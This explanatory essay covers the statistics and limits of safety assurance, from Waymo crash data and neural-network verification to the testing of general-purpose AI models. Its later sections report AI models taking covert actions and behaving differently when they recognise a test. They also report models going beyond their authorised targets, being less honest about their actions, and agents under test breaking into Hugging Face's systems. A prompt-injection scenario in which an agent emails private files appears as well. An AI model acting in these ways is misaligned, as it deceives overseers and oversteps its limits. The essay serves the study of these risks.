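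The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, has also checked Waymo's record independently. Its study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, compared about 50 million earlier Waymo miles with 222 billion miles driven by people. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 68% lower overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, the city where Waymo claims its largest reduction in injuries. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, and they adjust the human figures differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the gap between them is a good reason not to treat any one percentage as exact.

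The institute's full paper, *Rise of the machines*, reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure suggests that, at least overall, the cars don't make drivers behind hit them more often by braking abruptly out of caution.

### Other roads, other companies, new software

The percentage reductions in the table depend heavily on local drivers. Waymo's rate varies from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 to 6.71. A city with careful drivers would probably show a smaller reduction even if Waymo's cars drove just as well there. The results from the five areas are some evidence that the system still works when moved to another city, but none of the areas gets much snow, so the results are no evidence about driving in snow.

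Early results from a new city can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag reports that this came from only 555,000 miles. At the study's average human rate of about four crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance.

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven few miles on freeways. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities, saying it needed to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data included no Waymo crash connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company had found a weakness that the crash record did not show.

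Waymo's driving record doesn't support claims about other companies' cars. The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other operator had published enough mileage. Jang avoided this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across traffic made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This comparison doesn't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

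Software changes are harder to deal with. Waymo adds together the miles from all its releases, and the latest one may have driven only a small part of them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the fleet drove roughly 100 million in the next six months, or 17 million a month. If a new release ran on every car for one month and performed like the earlier ones, it would have about 11 injury crashes, compared with 64 for human drivers. That would be good evidence about injuries, but even with no deaths in that month, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate would be at least twelve times the human rate.

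Waymo, which has the best driving record in the industry, decides whether each release is safe enough beforehand, using a safety case and a set of tests. It uses the crash figures only as a check afterwards. This role for the driving record is much the same as the one aviation certifiers give to tests.

### What a solver can prove about a network

Solvers can prove some statements about a network's output for every input in a region, as they can for a limiter or an interlocking. Each unit in the network either passes on its total or replaces it with zero, and as long as no unit switches between the two, the output follows a linear formula. A solver could in principle check each pattern of passing and zeroed units separately, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns. It therefore calculates the range of values each unit's total can take, to show that many units can't switch within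 the region.

A solver that tracks only the range of each unit's values can produce bounds that are too wide. Suppose two units both calculate $\max(0, x)$ for the same $x$ between −1 and 1, and the output is their difference, which is always zero. Using only the fact that each unit lies between 0 and 1, the solver can bound the output no more tightly than between −1 and 1. To tighten the bound, it has to track how the units are related or divide the problem into cases, and for large networks it may run out of time.

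The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its advice came from a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. Each network has 300 units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks.

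One property says that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict. The solver checked this for aircraft within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying faster than 950 feet per second. It proved the property for all 42 networks on which it was tried. It found a counterexample to another property and ran out of time on some others.

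No feasible number of tests could establish as much about that region. But the proof doesn't apply at 1,900 feet, and it covers only one piece of advice, so it doesn't show whether the aircraft will miss each other after following a series of instructions. ACAS Xu is also an unusually easy case, because each input has a physical meaning and the table gives the right answer at each of its entries.

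The size of image networks makes proofs about them difficult. Durand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal verifiers were too slow and too limited for real aerospace models. The tools have improved, and since 2022 the benchmarks in their annual competition, VNN-COMP, have included an image classifier with 138 million weights. But the statement to prove about that network is only that its answer for one particular picture won't change if anywhere from one to all of the pixels are slightly altered.

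The runway-sign detector takes in 49,152 numbers per picture. If each can go up by one step, down by one step or stay the same, such a proof still covers 3⁴⁹¹⁵², or about 10²³⁴⁵¹, versions of the picture. To a person, almost all of them look the same. But if the camera moves a metre to the left, thousands of the numbers change by much more than one step, and the proof no longer applies.

A proof about a network can also fail to hold when the network runs on a real computer. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found altered pictures that fooled networks a verifier had marked as safe against such changes. The verification assumed exact arithmetic, but the networks ran with rounding.

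Proving that a network recognises pedestrians would require a formula over the pixels that defines which of all possible pictures contain a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write that formula, which is why engineers train a network instead, and faster solvers would not supply it. They can collect labelled pictures and prove something about how the network treats pictures close to each one, but a picture of a pedestrian in an unusual coat may not be close to any of them.

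The less ambitious method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) estimates what share of the small changes around a picture would make the network wrong, instead of checking whether any would. The results are then weighted by how often each kind of input occurs in use (the operational profile) to give the probability of error for a random input. This estimate draws on more evidence than a simple test score, but it is not a proof, and it will be wrong if the operational profile is wrong.

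## What follows for testing general-purpose AI models?

A pedestrian detector has one job, though nobody can write it as a formula. The same general-purpose AI model, such as one behind ChatGPT or Claude, may be used to draft a contract, answer a medical question or spend hours writing software on someone's computer. Developers still rely heavily on test results when deciding whether to release such a model.

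### What the statistics need

The $3/n$ rule worked for the Sizewell B reactor because engineers knew what could go wrong in the plant, roughly how often, and how the protection system should respond. The reactor also did not adapt its behavior to get around that system. A general-purpose model meets these conditions only in part.

A general-purpose AI model's operating domain has no clear boundary. The developer of a runway detector can limit its use to daylight and a range of two nautical miles, but a chatbot will receive whatever people type, even if its terms of service forbid some uses.

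Developers partly know the operational profile because they have records of how people used earlier models. These records are less helpful for an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools. Once a new model takes a different first step, the rest of the old record no longer applies. An agent's whole day of work may also count as only one trial, as with Ladkin and Littlewood's operating system, because each step depends on the earlier ones.

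Nobody has a full statement of correct behaviour either. A contract has many acceptable summaries, and lawyers may disagree about which ones are misleading. Developers often use another model as the oracle, but it may have the same weaknesses as the model under test.

Tests on random messages don't measure the risk from attackers, who choose what they send. Suppose that one in a billion ordinary messages would get a model to help with a cyberattack. A test of 3 million random messages would almost certainly produce no failures, and the resulting limit of one failure in a million would be correct for ordinary users. But an attacker who finds a message that works can send it every day and publish it. Developers hire people to look for such messages, which is useful, but the number they find depends on their skill and doesn't give a failure rate.

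### Tests that look like tests

A language model may also behave differently if its input looks like a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, then looked for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% after this training.

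The models' written reasoning often included statements that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model breaks a rule in a share $p$ of the tasks that it treats as real, and never in a task that it recognises as a test. If it recognises a share $r$ of the tests, then $n$ clean tests give a 95% upper limit of about

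$$p \approx \frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}.$$

With 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them as tests, 1% if it recognises 90%, and 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no limit. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, because a model may behave worse in a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models read up to 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions about where each came from. For a randomly chosen pair of one test transcript and one real one, the weakest models rank the test transcript as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, does so 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Within each of the three commercial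 families, the newest model did best.

These figures don't show that the models behave differently in tests. Li and colleagues asked the models directly and treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Examining a model's internal activity avoids having to ask it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, though an internal difference need not affect what a model does.

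More realistic tests would help. One method is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. But even when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, how test-like the conversation seemed still depended on which model had written the remaining text.

### Settings around the model

Developers can freeze a model's weights after training, but its behaviour still depends on many configuration parameters. These include its standing instructions, the tools it can use, how much it reasons before answering, what happens when a conversation grows too long, and which filters block harmful requests and answers.

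Consider a modest coding assistant with 10 sets of standing instructions, 8 tools that can be on or off, 6 levels of reasoning effort, 2 ways of handling long conversations and 3 filters that can be on or off. It has

$$10 \times 2^8 \times 6 \times 2 \times 2^3 = 245{,}760$$

configurations. Showing with 95% confidence that a certain failure happens in less than 1% of runs takes about 300 clean runs per configuration, or 74 million in all. At a minute each on a thousand machines, they would take 51 days.

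A pairwise covering array would need at least 60 configurations. But a model can give different answers to the same input, so running each configuration once isn't enough. Testers could easily miss a combination of settings that causes a failure in only 1% of runs.

Combinations of settings matter when testing general-purpose AI models. An assistant poses little risk of leaking private files if it can read them but can't send anything, or if it can send email but can't read the files. With both tools switched on, a hidden instruction in a web page might get it to email the files to a stranger.

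The limit of ten sets of instructions is also artificial, because many customers can write their own. A developer can limit the length of an instruction but can't list everything it might mean, so it can't meet DO-178C's condition for verifying a parameter file separately. The practical alternative is to approve a few configurations and block the rest, as aviation does for optional functions. A developer can do this in its own products, but customers who build on the model usually want to be able to change the settings.

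### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. The score compares a model's number of moves with that of human testers. A program called a harness shows the model each position and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores for one model on the same semi-private games:

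| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

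In a test of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had already found that such settings matter (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

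The two settings in the September table also interact. Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by up to 45 points under the standard harness but by about 3 under the adapter, partly because scores under the adapter are already so close to 100% that they have little room to rise. A tester who had tried the effort levels under only one harness would have misjudged their effect under the other. More reasoning also doesn't always help. Under the standard harness, "none" scored twice as high as "low".

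Both harnesses are useful. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own features. But their scores are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

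In a safety test, the choice of harness could change the decision. If a developer had agreed to add safeguards once a model scored 80% on some dangerous task, a gap like this one would mean that the same weights required safeguards when tested in one harness but not in the other.

### Which configuration does a system card describe?

Developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. They often test for dangerous abilities with the safety filters off. This is a sensible way to find the worst case if filters only ever reduce harm and the model has the best available tools and harness. But it doesn't measure how often the product that customers get will fail.

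According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time "without production safeguards" when given a difficult or impossible task, compared with 0% for Astra. Customers who used Sol with its safeguards on were using a different configuration from the one that produced the 48% result. The sentence reporting these figures also does not make clear whether Astra's safeguards were on.

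Even test results for a nearly finished product may not apply exactly to the released version. OpenAI warned in its 2024 system card for o1 that results for the production version could vary with its final parameters and standing instructions. In aviation, an index identifies the exact software that the authority approved. A system card could similarly list, beside each result, the model version, instructions, tools, harness, reasoning effort and filters used, and whether any customer could get that configuration. It would still lack results for the different configurations that customers use.

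*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) begins its questions for AI developers with "What is the system?" That question has many answers for a general-purpose model, so a safety claim needs to specify which system it covers.

### Argument as well as tests

A safety case would use test results as only part of its evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about deployment in a given context, so a case made for one configuration may not hold for another.

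Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that testing alone can't give very high confidence, and that engineers must thoroughly understand the internal design of critical components. An earlier version of the report calls near-complete understanding infeasible for machine learning. They therefore propose trusting the learned part less and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers understand. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they urge developers to aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

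Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds. Ordinary code could cap each refund at £100 and each day's total at £5,000, and a short proof would show that these caps hold for every message a customer could write. But no equally simple check could stop the agent from giving bad medical advice. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach therefore works best where a few well-defined actions could do most of the harm.

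OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models bring new complexity.

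Under OpenAI's guidelines for safer training, developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds that would block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. Several senior managers should each be able to veto a training run, as IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, and a run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

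In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. McDermid made a similar complaint about older safety standards.

An outside review that began in November 2026 is closer to a safety case, because it starts from explicit claims. OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to some of its internal resources. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The evidence about training is the closest to design evidence. The other claims also depend on detection, because tests and logs that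 show no subversion are weak evidence if a model could hide its reasoning.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from them, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to treat evaluators like employees, and the access falls short of that.

### Proof inside a model of the world

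*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a more ambitious plan with three parts. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier calculates a guaranteed limit on how likely the AI is to violate the specification. One could check each proposed action this way without proving anything about the whole network. This is a big advantage because solvers have proved broad safety properties only for small networks.

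For an AI that adjusts the heaters in a chemical plant, the world model could be equations for heat and pressure, and the specification could be a maximum temperature. Both would be much harder to write for an office agent that sends emails, because the world model would have to predict how people will react and the specification would have to include a formula for harm.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades world models by level, with no model at level 0 and a trained "black-box" simulator at level 1. Using a black-box simulator brings back the original problem, because someone then has to show that the simulator is right. Programs that give an explicit probability for each outcome would be easier to inspect, but people would have to build them for very complicated environments. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can assure the accuracy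 of a world model that depends on learned perception, as in a self-driving car.

The guarantee can't be stronger than confidence in the world model:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm when the model is right}) + P(\text{the model is wrong}).$$

If the verifier proves a limit of 10⁻⁶, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important, the overall limit is about 1%. Improving the proof to 10⁻⁹ would hardly change it. Adjusting the model's probabilities would hardly change it either, because better calibration can't recover a hazard that the model doesn't represent, as *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out.

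Both works recommend monitoring at run time, but this is a partial answer because some actions are hard to reverse. If the plant's temperature departs from the prediction, ordinary code can shut off the heaters, but an email is harder to recall once it has been sent.

### Release in stages

Many developers would say that they can't wait for a complete argument or proof, so the practical approach is to test what they can, release a model to a few people, watch it closely and expand from there. If 1,000 early users each give a model 100 tasks, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would happen about ten times, and a monitor that catches half of such failures would very probably detect at least one. The tasks are also real, so the model can't recognise them as a test, though it might behave differently if it detects the monitoring.

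OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was less honest about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to go ahead without permission.

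A staged release can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million tasks has only about a 1% chance of appearing in the first 100,000 tasks. At 100 million tasks a day, it would happen about ten times a day. Some failures may also do irreversible damage the first time they occur.

Testing may also need to start before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

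OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. If each of three layers misses one dangerous action in 100, together they miss one in a million only if they fail independently, and the N-version experiments give reason to doubt that they do. Attempts to break out help test the layers, but they provide weaker evidence about a later, more capable model.

There is no agreed standard for any of this, though thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, describes a further OpenAI proposal, under which companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed limit on capability. The limits would be based on other evaluations as well as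 perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also would not reflect the effect of a different harness, because the same weights would have the same perplexity whether they scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The developer would have to use the other evaluations to detect that difference, and the result would again depend on which configurations the developer tested.
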